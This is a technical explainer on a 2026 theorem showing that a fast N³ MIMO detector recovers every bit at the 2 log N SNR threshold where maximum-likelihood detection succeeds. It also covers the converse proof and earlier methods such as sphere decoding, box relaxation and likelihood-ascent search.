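# The 2026 proof, found with GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, that a fast MIMO detector can match maximum likelihood

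## The detection problem and the result in brief

A multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) radio link has several transmitting and several receiving antennas. The transmitted signals arrive mixed together, and MIMO detection is the task of working out which bits were sent. The most reliable way to do this is to compare the received signal with every message the transmitter could have sent, but the number of possible messages grows exponentially with the number of antennas. Engineers have therefore used faster, less reliable methods since the 1990s, and theorists have asked how much less reliable a fast method has to be.

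*Polynomial-Time MIMO Detection at the Maximum-Likelihood Threshold* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) proves that, for a standard random model of the radio channel with a large number of antennas, a fast detector recovers every bit at essentially the lowest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, signal power divided by noise power) at which exhaustive comparison can. The detector needs about N³ operations for N bits. Two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, found the proof under Papailiopoulos's direction.

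Dimitris Papailiopoulos, an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, is on leave at Microsoft Research as a principal researcher in the AI Frontiers lab, according to Microsoft Research's *Dimitris Papailiopoulos*. The university's staff profile, *Dimitris Papailiopoulos*, lists machine learning, coding theory and optimization as research interests. In 2010, Papailiopoulos co-wrote a paper on this type of detection problem with Babak Hassibi and Alexandros Dimakis.

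The result was public by 9 August 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 published *GPT-5.6和Fable联手，解决了一道悬了25年的数学难题* (2026) (roughly, "GPT-5.6 and Fable team up to solve a maths problem open for 25 years") and the physicist Florent Krzakala posted a reply to the result. Papailiopoulos completed the arXiv version of the paper after Krzakala's reply and cites it there. The 25-year figure also appears at the top of a University of Wisconsin-Madison press summary, *US Professor Uses AI To Solve Wireless Problem That Stumped Researchers*. 量子位 counts from 2001, when Hassibi and Haris Vikalo published an analysis of a faster search method. One could also reasonably count from 1989, the date of the first proof that the general problem is hard, or from 2009, when researchers identified the SNR that the new detector matches.

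### How the signals mix

Each receiving antenna picks up waves from all the transmitting antennas, some directly and some after reflecting off walls and other surfaces. A University of Illinois article describes MIMO as a method of using these multiple paths to multiply the capacity of a radio link, and as an essential component of 5G. The gain is possible because each receiving antenna picks up a different mixture of the same unknown bits, which gives the receiver several equations for those bits.

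A link with two antennas at each end shows the effect. Suppose the first receiving antenna picks up the first transmitting antenna at strength 1 and the second at strength 0.6, while the second receiving antenna picks them up at strengths 0.3 and 0.9. (The four numbers come from an exercise in TU Berlin's textbook chapter *The MIMO Detection Problem*.) If the transmitter sends +1 from the first antenna and −1 from the second, then without noise the two receiving antennas register 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The receiver has to recover +1 and −1 from noisy versions of these values.

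Papailiopoulos's theorem concerns the same situation with N antennas at each end:

y = √(ρ/N)·Hx* + w

The symbols have these meanings:

- x* is the transmitted word, a list of N signs, each +1 or −1. Each sign carries one bit.
- H is the channel matrix, an N×N table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the strength with which the signal from transmitting antenna j reaches receiving antenna i. Every entry is an independent draw from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
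- w is the noise, a list of N further independent draws from the same distribution, one for each receiving antenna.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the SNR.
- y is the received signal, a list of N numbers.

The receiver is given y, H and ρ, and has to find x*. Real receivers estimate H by measuring how known test signals, called pilots, arrive, but in this model H is already known exactly.

The factor √(ρ/N) makes ρ the SNR. Each entry of Hx* is a sum of N independent Gaussian numbers, some with their signs reversed, so its variance is N. Multiplying the entry by √(ρ/N) changes its variance to ρ. The noise has variance 1, so the average signal power at each receiving antenna is ρ times the noise power, however many antennas there are.

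### Maximum-likelihood detection

Without noise, the receiver could easily recover the bits by solving N linear equations in N unknowns, using the elimination method taught in school. With noise, the solutions are generally not exactly +1 or −1, and rounding each one to the nearer of the two can get some bits wrong.

A more careful receiver tests whole words. For any candidate word x, it computes the signal that x would have produced without noise and measures how far the actual signal lies from it. The squared distance is the cost of the candidate:

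f(x) = ‖y − √(ρ/N)·Hx‖²

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, so the receiver squares the N differences and adds them up. Maximum-likelihood (ML) detection chooses a word with the lowest cost. Under Gaussian noise, the probability density of receiving y after the transmitter sent x is proportional to e^(−f(x)/2), so a word with the lowest cost makes the received signal most likely.

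The two-antenna example has four candidates. The transmitter sends (+1, −1) twice, with ρ = 2 so that the factor √(ρ/N) equals 1. The first time the noise is (0.3, −0.2) and the receiver gets (0.7, −0.8). The second time the noise is stronger, (−0.6, 0.8), and the receiver gets (−0.2, 0.2).

| Candidate word | Signal without noise | Cost, first transmission | Cost, second transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
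| (+1, +1) | (1.6, 1.2) | 4.81 | 4.24 |
| (+1, −1), the word sent | (0.4, −0.6) | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| (−1, +1) | (−0.4, 0.6) | 3.17 | 0.20 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1.6, −1.2) | 5.45 | 3.92 |

ML detection gives the right answer for the first transmission and the wrong one for the second, where the noise has pushed the signal closer to what a different word would have produced. The receiver cannot tell that this has happened. 量子位's description of ML detection as foolproof for anyone willing to wait is true only when the SNR is high enough. If all words are equally likely in advance, no detector has a lower probability of returning a wrong word, so at any SNR where ML detection fails, every other detector fails too.

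The trouble is the number of candidates. With two choices for each of N signs there are 2^N words:

| N | Candidate words, 2^N | N³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10^301 | 1,000,000,000 |

At N = 10 the search is trivial. At N = 100, a machine that tested a billion billion words per second would need some 40,000 years, and at N = 1,000 no conceivable machine would finish. Commercial systems use fewer antennas but send more than one bit from each, so the number of candidates still rises quickly. TU Berlin calculates that four antennas give 65,536 candidates when each chooses among 16 signal values, already too many for hardware that must decide at gigabits per second, and about 4.3 billion when each chooses among 256. *Near-Optimal Low-Complexity MIMO Detection via Structured Reduced-Search Enumeration* (Vijayan, 2026) likewise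 describes exact ML detection as "computationally prohibitive" for larger systems and proposes testing a short list of well-chosen candidates instead.

The last column of the table shows what a fast algorithm would need. An ordinary processor takes about a second to run a billion steps. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size, such as N² or N³. O(N³), read "order N cubed", means at most a constant times N³ once N is large.

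### Hard in the worst case, open on average

In 1989 the information theorist Sergio Verdú proved that finding the word with the lowest cost is NP-hard. He was studying a receiver that separates the signals of many users sharing one frequency band, but the mathematical task is the same. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly with a suitable hint. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

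Verdú's theorem shows that no polynomial-time method finds the best word for every possible H and y, unless P = NP. NP-hardness alone does not imply 量子位's stronger claim that any algorithm must take exponential time on some inputs. The hard cases may be very special tables of numbers that someone would have to construct on purpose. As 量子位 points out, reflections off buildings are not designed to defeat a receiver, and a channel that arises at random may almost never be one of the hard cases.

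That leaves the average-case question of whether a fast algorithm can succeed on nearly all random channels. It might not, since some problems, including those cryptography depends on, are hard even on random instances. Many statistical problems also have a computational-statistical gap, a range of noise levels where exhaustive search finds the hidden answer but the known fast methods don't. Papailiopoulos asked whether MIMO detection with a Gaussian channel has such a gap, meaning that a polynomial-time detector needs a higher SNR than exhaustive search to recover the transmitted word.

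A fast detector for random channels would not contradict Verdú's result. It may fail on rare bad channels, and it has to find only the word the transmitter sent, which at a high enough SNR is also the maximum-likelihood word. Verdú's setting includes received signals that do not come from any particular transmitted word.

### Every bit, with no code to help

The answer depends on what counts as success. Engineers commonly measure a detector by its bit-error rate, the average fraction of bits it gets wrong. Papailiopoulos's theorem concerns exact recovery, which means getting all N bits right, with a probability of failure that tends to zero as N grows. A detector that gets one bit wrong in a 1,000-bit word has an error rate of only 0.1% on that word, but it has failed at exact recovery.

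The two measures diverge further as N grows. If a detector gets √N bits wrong, it makes 100 errors at N = 10,000, or 1%, and 1,000 errors at N = 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Its error rate falls toward zero even though the number of errors grows without limit. A proof that the average error rate vanishes therefore cannot establish exact recovery, which requires the individual bits to be far more reliable. If errors struck the bits of a 1,000-bit word independently, an error rate of 0.1% would give a fully correct word only about 37% of the time, and raising that to 99% would take an error rate near 0.001%.

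ML detection minimises the word-error rate, the stricter measure. TU Berlin warns students not to assume that it also minimises the bit-error rate, a common mistake. Minimising the bit-error rate takes a different detector, which decides each bit separately by weighing all the possible words. At high SNR, the two detectors give practically the same answers.

The problem is also uncoded. Practical radio systems protect their data with an error-correcting code, in which the transmitter adds redundant bits that let the receiver repair a limited number of mistakes. With a good code, a link can carry even very long messages reliably at a constant SNR. Papailiopoulos's model has no redundancy, so all 2^N words are possible messages and no later step can repair a bit that the detector got wrong. At a constant SNR, noise would have some fixed chance of spoiling each bit, and with enough bits it would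 almost surely spoil at least one. Exact recovery without a code therefore requires an SNR that rises with N.

### The theorem

Papailiopoulos proved a statement with two halves, in which log is the natural logarithm:

- If ρ is at least 2 log N, the fast detector recovers every bit, with a probability of failure that tends to zero as N grows.
- If ρ is slightly lower than 2 log N, even ML detection fails, with a probability that tends to one.

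The detector makes a quick linear estimate of the word, rounds it to signs, and then flips single bits while a flip lowers the cost enough. ML detection fails below a threshold of roughly 2 log N because the noise then makes some word that differs from the transmitted one in a single bit fit the received signal better. Exhaustive search was known before 2026 to succeed above this threshold. The main advance is that a polynomial-time detector also succeeds there. The random problem therefore has no computational-statistical gap to first order, meaning that the threshold's leading term, including its coefficient 2, is the same for both methods.

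The required SNR grows slowly with the number of bits N. The value of 2 log N is about 9.2 for 100 bits, 13.8 for 1,000 and 27.6 for a million, so going from a thousand bits to a million only doubles it. These values show only the scale, because the theorem describes a limit as N grows and gives no useful failure probability for a particular radio link with, say, 64 antennas.

The probability in the theorem is over the random channel and the random noise. It is the same for any transmitted word, because reversing the sign of a bit has the same effect on the received signal as reversing the signs in the corresponding column of H, and a Gaussian column with its signs reversed is just as likely as the original. For each word, then, the detector succeeds on nearly all channels. Papailiopoulos does not make the stronger claim that a single channel works for all 2^N words at once. The operation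 count assumes, as is common in theoretical work, that a computer can add, multiply or compare real numbers exactly in one step.

"Slightly lower" means at or below 2 log N − log log N − s, where s is any quantity that grows without limit as N does, but more slowly than log N. Papailiopoulos proved that ML detection fails for every ρ in this range. The theorem leaves open the narrow band between this bound and 2 log N. For N = 1,000, log log N is about 1.9 and 2 log N is about 13.8, and the ratio of the first to the second shrinks toward zero as N increases.

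## Why every bit becomes recoverable at an SNR of 2 log N

The threshold of 2 log N comes from the words that differ from the transmitted one in exactly one bit. A word of N bits has N such neighbours, and ML detection fails whenever one of them fits the received signal better than the transmitted word does. At low SNR, the noise almost always makes at least one neighbour fit better. As the SNR rises, better-fitting neighbours become rarer, and their expected number drops below one near 2 log N. Words with several wrong bits can also fit better, but they do not raise the threshold to first order.

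### The cost of one wrong bit

When the receiver tests the transmitted word, its prediction accounts for everything in the received signal except the noise w, so the cost is ‖w‖². Flipping bit i changes the prediction by twice the contribution of transmitting antenna i. Let h be column i of the channel matrix, multiplied by the sign that antenna i sent. After the flip, the mismatch between received and predicted signal is w + 2√(ρ/N)·h, and the cost has changed by

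‖w + 2√(ρ/N)·h‖² − ‖w‖² = 4T, where T = (ρ/N)‖h‖² + √(ρ/N)·(h·w)

The dot product h·w is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The first part of T is a penalty for the wrong bit and is always positive. The second part can be positive or negative, depending on how the noise lines up with h. The neighbour has a lower cost than the transmitted word when T is negative, which requires noise that points strongly enough against h.

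The second transmission in the two-antenna example gives a quick check. The noise was w = (−0.6, 0.8) and ρ/N was 1. The second antenna sent −1 through the column (0.6, 0.9), so h = (−0.6, −0.9), ‖h‖² = 1.17 and h·w = −0.36. T is therefore 0.81, and flipping the second bit raises the cost by 3.24, from 1.00 to 4.24. Flipping the first bit raises it by 2.92. ML detection instead chose a word that differed from the transmitted one in both bits, so one-bit neighbours do not explain every failure of a very small system.

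The squared length ‖h‖² is a sum of N squared Gaussian numbers, with mean N and typical deviations of about √(2N). In a large system these deviations are small relative to N, so the first part of T is close to ρ. The second part has mean zero and a standard deviation close to √ρ. T is therefore approximately ρ + √ρ·g, where g is a standard Gaussian number, and it is negative when g is below −√ρ.

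The probability of this is Q(√ρ). The function Q(t), the Gaussian tail, is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t, which by symmetry is also the probability that it falls below −t. It shrinks very quickly: Q(1) is about 0.16, Q(2) about 0.023, Q(3) about 0.0013 and Q(4) about 0.00003. For large t,

Q(t) ≈ e^(−t²/2) / (t√(2π))

Q(√ρ) is also roughly the error rate of a receiver that is given the other N − 1 bits. Such a receiver could subtract the other antennas' contributions and decide a single sign from the remaining signal. Its best decision is wrong exactly when T is negative. Mixing the signals should therefore raise an ideal detector's error rate very little at high SNR. Tse and Verdú (2000), in *Optimum asymptotic multiuser efficiency of randomly spread CDMA*, proved a result of this kind for many users who share a radio band through random codes, a problem of the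 same mathematical form. In the high-SNR limit, the lowest achievable bit-error rate behaves like that of a user with the band to itself.

### Counting the better neighbours

Each of the N neighbours has a lower cost than the transmitted word with probability about Q(√ρ), so the expected number of better neighbours is about N·Q(√ρ). Papailiopoulos locates the threshold by asking when this number is about 1. With the approximation for Q, the condition is

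N·e^(−ρ/2) / √(2πρ) = 1

Taking logarithms gives ρ = 2 log N − log(2πρ). Since ρ is itself close to 2 log N, the last term is close to log(4π log N), which equals log log N + log 4π. The solution is therefore

ρ = 2 log N − log log N + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a quantity that stays bounded as N grows. In this calculation it tends to −log 4π, or about −2.5. The leading term is there because e^(−ρ/2) has to offset the number of neighbours, N. The smaller term log log N comes from the √ρ in the denominator of the Gaussian tail. Approximate message passing, an iterative estimation method whose theory draws on statistical physics, leads to the same prediction, correction included.

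For N = 1,000, 2 log N is 13.8, or 11.4 decibels (dB). The square root of 13.8 is 3.72, Q(3.72) is about 0.0001, and the expected number of better neighbours is about 0.10. At half that SNR (3 dB lower), the expected number is about 4.3. The worked numbers in this section are this report's own calculations.

| N | 2 log N | Expected better neighbours at this SNR | At half this SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
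| 1,000 | 13.8 (11.4 dB) | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 (14.4 dB) | 0.073 | 101 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 41.4 (16.2 dB) | 0.061 | about 2,650 |

At half the threshold the number grows almost as fast as √N. At the threshold it shrinks toward zero, but only in proportion to 1/√(log N), so even a billion bits leave an expected 0.06 better neighbours. An ML detector for 1,000 bits at 11.4 dB would still return a wrong word in roughly one transmission in ten. The count reaches exactly 1 at an SNR of about 9.5 for N = 1,000, well below 13.8, because log log N and the bounded term are still large compared with 2 log N at this size. (The approximation also ignores the variation in column lengths, which raises the figure of 0.10 by about 5%.)

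### Earlier proofs that ML detection succeeds

An expected 0.10 better neighbours does not prove that ML detection works, because the other 2^N − N − 1 wrong words must also have higher costs than the transmitted word. Hansen, Hassibi and colleagues (2009) analysed all the wrong words together in *Near-Optimal Detection in MIMO Systems using Gibbs Sampling*. They were studying a detector that changes bits at random, favouring lower costs, and needed to know at what SNR the ML word is the transmitted one.

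They used the union bound, which says that the chance of any of several bad events is at most the sum of their chances. For one word with k wrong bits, they showed that the probability of a cost no higher than the transmitted word's is at most (1 + kρ/N)^(−N/2). This is a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability of a rare event by averaging an exponential function. Writing C(N, k) for the number of words with exactly k wrong bits, they obtained

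P(ML fails) ≤ Σ C(N, k)·(1 + kρ/N)^(−N/2), summed over k from 1 to N

Very many words have a large share of wrong bits, but each is extremely unlikely to fit the received signal better than the transmitted word. About e^(0.69N) words have half their bits wrong, while at ρ = 13.8 the bound on this probability for each is about e^(−1.03N). Hansen and colleagues found that terms in which k, the number of wrong bits, is proportional to N vanish as long as the SNR grows without limit, however slowly. The term for k = 1 is approximately N·e^(−ρ/2), which can vanish only if ρ is above 2 log N. They sketched a proof that the failure probability of ML detection tends to zero if the SNR exceeds 2 log N.

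The sketch does not quite support that conclusion. If ρ is 2 log N + 1, the one-bit term tends to e^(−1/2), or about 0.61, rather than zero as N grows. *Optimized Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Signal Detection in MIMO Systems* (Hassibi, Hansen and colleagues, 2013) restates the condition in Lemma IV.2 as an SNR above 2 log N + f(N), where f(N) is any function that grows without limit. The proof needs this margin because the Chernoff bound omits the factor 1/√(2πρ) in the Gaussian tail. For N = 1,000 and ρ = 13.8, the one-bit term of the bound is about 1.05, ten times the expected number of better neighbours.

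Papailiopoulos credits these two papers with discovering that ML detection succeeds from an SNR of about 2 log N upward, and notes that neither proved that it fails below. Hansen and colleagues wrote that the one-bit term requires an SNR above 2 log N, but this is required only for their upper bound on the failure probability to vanish. The failure probability itself could still be small when the bound is large.

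### Proving that ML detection fails below the threshold

In information theory, a proof that recovery is impossible is called a converse, and a large expected number of better neighbours is not enough to give one. All N comparisons involve the same noise, so they are not independent, and an average of 4.3 could in principle come from a few transmissions with hundreds of better neighbours and many with none.

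Papailiopoulos proves the converse at the SNR

ρ₀ = 2 log N − log log N − s

where s is the slowly growing quantity from the theorem. Call a bit bad if flipping it alone lowers the cost of the transmitted word. The proof shows that at least one bit is bad at ρ₀, with probability tending to one, and that the same is then true at every lower SNR.

The extension to lower SNRs follows from dividing T by √ρ, which gives √ρ·‖h‖²/N + (h·w)/√N. For a fixed channel and fixed noise, this quantity can only decrease as ρ decreases. If it is negative at ρ₀, it is also negative at every lower SNR, so a bit that is bad at ρ₀ remains bad there.

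At ρ₀ the proof begins with a single column and treats the noise as fixed. Let g = (h·w)/‖w‖, the component of h in the direction of the noise. Since a Gaussian column has no preferred direction, g is a standard Gaussian number. In terms of g, the bit is bad exactly when

g < −√(ρ₀/N)·‖h‖²/‖w‖

‖h‖² and ‖w‖² are normally close to N, which makes the right-hand side close to −√ρ₀. Papailiopoulos allows each squared length a relative error of up to N^(−1/4) in the unfavourable direction. If the errors stay within that bound and N is large, the bit is certainly bad whenever g lands in the interval of width 1/√ρ₀ whose upper end is −(1 + 5N^(−1/4))·√ρ₀.

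The probability that g lands in the interval is at least the width multiplied by the lowest density there. This far out, the Gaussian density falls by a factor of about e over a distance of 1/√ρ₀, so the interval is long enough to hold a fixed share of the tail. The result is a probability of at least about

(1/e)·e^(−ρ₀/2) / √(2πρ₀)

This is the earlier estimate of Q(√ρ₀) reduced by a factor of e, and the growing quantity s easily absorbs a constant factor.

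The quantities g and ‖h‖ are not independent, since a column with a large component along the noise also tends to be long. Papailiopoulos avoids describing their joint behaviour by subtracting the whole probability that the column is too long. That probability is at most 2e^(−√N/8), which is negligible for large N because the probability of the interval is at least of order 1/(N√(log N)).

The last step brings in all N columns. They are independent of one another and of the noise, so once the noise is fixed, the N tests really are independent. If each bit is bad with probability p, the chance that none is bad is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−Np). It remains to show that Np grows without limit. Substituting ρ₀ gives

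e^(−ρ₀/2) = (1/N)·√(log N)·e^(s/2)

The factor √(2πρ₀) in the denominator of p is close to √(4π log N), so the two factors of √(log N) cancel. Np is then at least about e^(s/2)/(e√(4π)), or 0.10·e^(s/2), which grows without limit. The proof subtracts log log N to get this cancellation. At an SNR of 2 log N − s, a factor of √(log N) would remain in the denominator, and a slowly growing s would be too small to offset it.

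The noise is too short for the argument with probability at most 2e^(−√N/8), and reversing the signs of columns extends the result to every transmitted word. The proof is meant for very large N. At N = 1,000, the allowance 5N^(−1/4) is 0.89, which nearly doubles the distance g has to reach. The bounds are therefore not useful in practice at that size, although the simple count N·Q(√ρ) is already informative.

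### Every other detector fails too

An appendix to the paper extends the converse from ML detection to every possible detector, including those that make random choices. A detector that ignores the received signal and always returns the same word never fails when the transmitter sends that word. Papailiopoulos therefore uses the minimax risk, the lowest failure probability that any detector can guarantee for its worst transmitted word.

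A standard argument from decision theory shows that the minimax risk tends to one at all SNRs up to ρ₀. Suppose the transmitter chooses among the 2^N words with equal probability. No detector then has a higher average chance of success than ML detection, and below the threshold that chance tends to zero. Every detector's average failure probability therefore tends to one, and so does its failure probability on its worst word, which is at least as high as the average.

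*Optimal variable selection and adaptive noisy Compressed Sensing* (Ndaoud and Tsybakov, 2018) also bounds the performance of every possible method for a related problem, finding which entries of a mostly zero list are nonzero from noisy measurements. It compares each method with an oracle that decides one entry while knowing all the others. In MIMO detection, the same comparison shows that any detector gets at least about N·Q(√ρ) bits wrong on average when all words are equally likely. But a detector with a high average number of wrong bits could still recover many words perfectly, so for exact recovery the proof still needs the independence of the columns.

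ML detection minimizes the average failure probability, so on average it fails no more often than Papailiopoulos's fast detector. By symmetry, ML detection is equally reliable for every word, so it also succeeds at every SNR from 2 log N upward. This removes the margin f(N) from the lemma of Hassibi and colleagues and confirms the 2009 statement, which claimed slightly more than its proof established.

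### The band that remains open

The theorem leaves open a band of SNRs of width log log N + s. If we ignore s, the band runs from 11.9 to 13.8 for N = 1,000, a width of about 0.65 dB. For a million bits, it runs from 25.0 to 27.6, a width of about 0.43 dB.

量子位 describes 2 log N as a precise dividing line below which even ML detection starts to make mistakes, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. At any finite size ML detection also makes some mistakes above the line, and the theorem does not establish whether recovery fails just below it. The count of better neighbours, N·Q(√ρ), tends to zero once ρ exceeds 2 log N − log log N by a growing amount, which suggests that ML detection already succeeds in most of the band. The theorem does not establish whether a fast detector could also succeed there, so a small computational-statistical gap inside the band remains possible.

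For one earlier fast detector, called box relaxation, the corresponding transition is known in full. Its first-order threshold is 4 log N, twice that of ML detection. Hu and Lu (2020), in *The Limiting Poisson Law of Massive MIMO Detection with Box Relaxation*, proved that near this threshold the number of wrong bits follows a Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of rare and nearly independent events. Converted to the SNR used here, their formula says that at

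ρ = 4 log N − 2 log log N − 2 log 4π + 4x

the probability of recovering every bit tends to e^(−e^(−x)) for any fixed number x. That is about 7% at x = −1, 37% at x = 0 and 87% at x = 2. If better one-bit neighbours were the only cause of ML failures and also followed a Poisson distribution, ML detection would have the same success curve at ρ = 2 log N − log log N − log 4π + 2x. Papailiopoulos's theorem does not establish such a curve.

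## What earlier detectors could and could not guarantee

By 2009 engineers knew that exhaustive search recovers every bit once the SNR reaches about 2 log N. They also had several much faster detectors, some of which came close to it in simulations, but none had been proven both fast and exact at that SNR. Sphere decoding finds the maximum-likelihood word but can take far too long. Box relaxation is fast but needs twice the SNR. Bit flipping and random walks did well in simulations, but their proofs were incomplete.

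### Sphere decoding

A sphere decoder considers only the words whose predicted signal lies within a chosen radius of the received signal. If this sphere contains any words, the one whose predicted signal is closest to the received signal is the ML word. Ulrich Fincke and Michael Pohst published the underlying search method in 1985.

The decoder builds words one bit at a time. It first rotates the received signal and the channel matrix so that the last equation contains one unknown bit, the one before it contains two, and so on. A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so a word's squared distance from the received signal is still a sum of N squares, but the last j squares now depend on only j bits. If those j squares add up to more than the squared radius, the full sum will too, whatever the remaining bits are, so the decoder can discard every word that contains those j bits.

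The running time depends on how early this happens. In *On the expected complexity of sphere decoding* (2001), Hassibi and Vikalo averaged the search's running time over the noise and the channel and found a closed formula for the average. They described it as polynomial over a wide range of noise levels and often "sub-cubic", meaning that it grows more slowly than N³, and concluded that ML detection could run in real time. They published two longer papers in 2005. *On the sphere-decoding algorithm I. Expected complexity* presented the average-case analysis, and *On the sphere-decoding algorithm II. Generalizations, second-order statistics, and applications to communications* extended it to complex-valued signals and reported roughly cubic running time for many antenna numbers and data rates.

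Jaldén and Ottersten (2004), in *An exponential lower bound on the expected complexity of sphere decoding*, called the belief in polynomial cost "a misconception", though they agreed that the cost is comparable to that of polynomial-time algorithms at moderate sizes. In 2005 they proved that the expected cost grows exponentially with N at every fixed SNR. Papailiopoulos restates their bound for the square channel with ±1 signals:

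expected cost ≥ 2^(N/(4ρ+2)) − 1

A short averaging argument gives the same formula. The transmitted word's squared distance from the received signal is ‖w‖², which is close to N, so the squared radius has to be about N or the sphere will usually miss the transmitted word. If the decoder picks the first j bits at random, the corresponding j squares add up to at most (2ρ + 1)j on average, where j comes from the noise and the rest from wrong bits. A non-negative quantity exceeds twice its average at most half the time, so when j is at most N/(4ρ+2), at least half of the 2^j partial words survive on average. Adding these survivors over all such j gives the bound.

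The bound remains small for a surprisingly long time. At ρ = 2 log N it takes these values:

| N | ρ = 2 log N | Lower bound on expected cost | N³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | about 5 | 10^6 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | about 181,000 | 10^9 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | about 6 × 10^39 | 10^12 |

At this SNR the bound overtakes N³ only near N = 2,100. A high SNR delays the growth further. At a fixed SNR of 10 the bound doubles about every 42 bits, and at 100 about every 400. An engineer with a few dozen antennas could therefore measure roughly cubic cost while the same algorithm was exponential in the limit. (The real cost can be much higher than the bound, so the small values do not prove that sphere decoding is fast at those sizes.)

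The threshold SNR, 2 log N, rises with N, so sphere decoding's running time there grows slightly slower than exponentially. The exponent is of order N/log N, which means the running time still grows faster than any polynomial. Sphere decoding therefore could not be used to show that polynomial time is enough at the threshold.

### Convex relaxations

The cost function is easy to minimise over the real numbers, but hard when every entry must be exactly +1 or −1. A convex relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, under which every local minimum is also a global minimum. The detector then solves this easier problem and rounds the result.

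Multiplying out the cost gives terms of the form x_i·x_j, where each x_i is a sign. Semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new unknown X_ij, and it can handle terms in a single x_i the same way by adding one extra sign. It keeps two properties of actual products of signs. Each X_ii equals 1, and the table X is positive semidefinite, meaning that the sum of c_i·c_j·X_ij is never negative for any numbers c_1 to c_N. It drops the requirement that all the entries of X be products of signs from a single word. Standard software can solve the resulting problem in polynomial time.

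Researchers proved several things about this method, but Papailiopoulos notes that none of them gives exact recovery at an SNR proportional to log N on the square Gaussian channel:

- Kisialiou and Luo, and separately So, showed in 2010 that the cost it reaches is probably within a certain factor of the lowest. Such a guarantee still allows wrong bits. For N = 1,000 and ρ = 13.8, the transmitted word costs about 1,000 and each of the first few wrong bits adds about 55, so a word with 18 wrong bits costs only about twice as much.
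- In 2008 Jaldén and Ottersten showed that it has the same diversity order as ML detection. Diversity order is the rate at which the error probability falls as the SNR rises for a fixed number of antennas. It gives no information about what happens when the number of antennas grows too.
- Lu and colleagues (2019) and Jiang and colleagues (2021) found conditions on the channel and noise under which the relaxed solution is already a word of signs. Nobody had used these conditions to prove recovery of every bit at logarithmic SNR in this model.

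Box relaxation, a simpler method, minimises the original cost over all lists of N numbers between −1 and +1, then takes the sign of each number. Hu and Lu proved that its threshold is 4 log N. Papailiopoulos knew of no other earlier proof that a polynomial-time detector achieves exact recovery at logarithmic SNR in this model.

The factor of two over ML detection arises because box relaxation performs as if it had lost N/2 observations. With δ observations per bit, Hu and Lu's threshold for box relaxation is 2 log N/(δ − ½), while counting one-bit neighbours gives 2 log N/δ for ML detection. At high SNR, about half of the N numbers end up at the correct end of their range and the rest lie inside it. Those inside can move in either direction to fit the noise, and each uses up roughly one observation. On a square channel, this uses up half the observations. With twice as many observations as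 bits, it uses up only a quarter, and the penalty shrinks from 3 dB to about 1.2 dB. With half as many observations as bits or fewer, box relaxation fails even without noise.

Box relaxation therefore fails on the square channel at an SNR of 2 log N, and a better proof could not change that. For N = 1,000, Hu and Lu's formula gives an average of about 4.3 wrong bits at that SNR. The factor of two is in signal power, although some news reports about the 2026 theorem described it as twice the complexity. The older detector already ran in polynomial time, but for a thousand bits it needed an SNR of 27.6 instead of 13.8.

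### Bit flipping and local minima

Likelihood-ascent search (LAS), studied since at least 1998, starts with a complete word, usually a rounded linear estimate, and flips single bits that raise the likelihood. It stops when no single flip helps. Each flip takes little computation because the receiver can update its calculations instead of starting again. *The Family of LML Detectors and the Family of LAS Detectors* (2024) gives the complexity per bit as order N when the search tests single flips. Versions that also test pairs, triples and larger groups need more computation, up to 2^N when the search tests every possible group and so becomes ML detection.

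LAS can stop at a local minimum, a word that no single flip improves although a better word exists further away. In the first transmission of the two-antenna example from the first section, the word (−1, +1) has an objective value of 3.17, and its two neighbours have values of 4.81 and 5.45. A search that starts at (−1, +1) therefore stops there. The transmitted word (+1, −1) has a value of only 0.13, but to reach it the search would have to flip both bits at once.

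Mohammed, Chockalingam and Rajan (2008), in *Asymptotic Analysis of the Performance of LAS Algorithm for Large-MIMO Detection*, argued that this problem disappears as the number of antennas grows. They stated a theorem that the error probability of LAS converges to that of ML detection for a square channel in which each antenna sends two bits.

Their argument compares group flips with single flips. Let a_i be antenna i's contribution to the current word's noiseless signal. Flipping bits i and j together changes the cost by the sum of the two individual changes plus 8(a_i·a_j). If all the contributions were at right angles to each other, these dot products would be zero and the individual changes would add up. A group flip could then lower the cost only if some single flip did, so every local minimum would be an ML word. In a large random channel, any two given contributions are nearly at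 right angles. Their dot product is typically of order √N, while their squared lengths are about N.

From this Mohammed and colleagues derived their Theorem 1, which concerns a fixed word d. If no single flip improves d, the probability that d is the ML word tends to one. In Theorem 2 they replaced d with the output of LAS. By definition no single flip improves this output, so they concluded that it is almost certainly the ML word.

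Papailiopoulos identifies the substitution as the gap. A statement about a fixed word allows a small probability that the word is an exception. But LAS chooses its output after seeing the channel and the noise, and the exceptions are the words where it can get stuck. Even if each word is very unlikely to be an exception, there may be many exceptions among the 2^N words. Similarly, a given lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but that probability doesn't apply to a ticket chosen after the draw.

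For a fixed word x, ‖Hx‖² is usually close to the sum of the columns' squared lengths, about N², because the columns are nearly orthogonal. The probability that it is less than a fifth of this is roughly e^(−0.40N). But there are about e^(0.69N) words, so a random channel has on average roughly e^(0.29N) words for which the approximation is off by a factor of more than five. Any proof about LAS has to rule out the search ending at a word where such deviations matter, which requires a bound that holds simultaneously for all the words LAS might reach. Papailiopoulos's proof supplies such a bound near the transmitted word.

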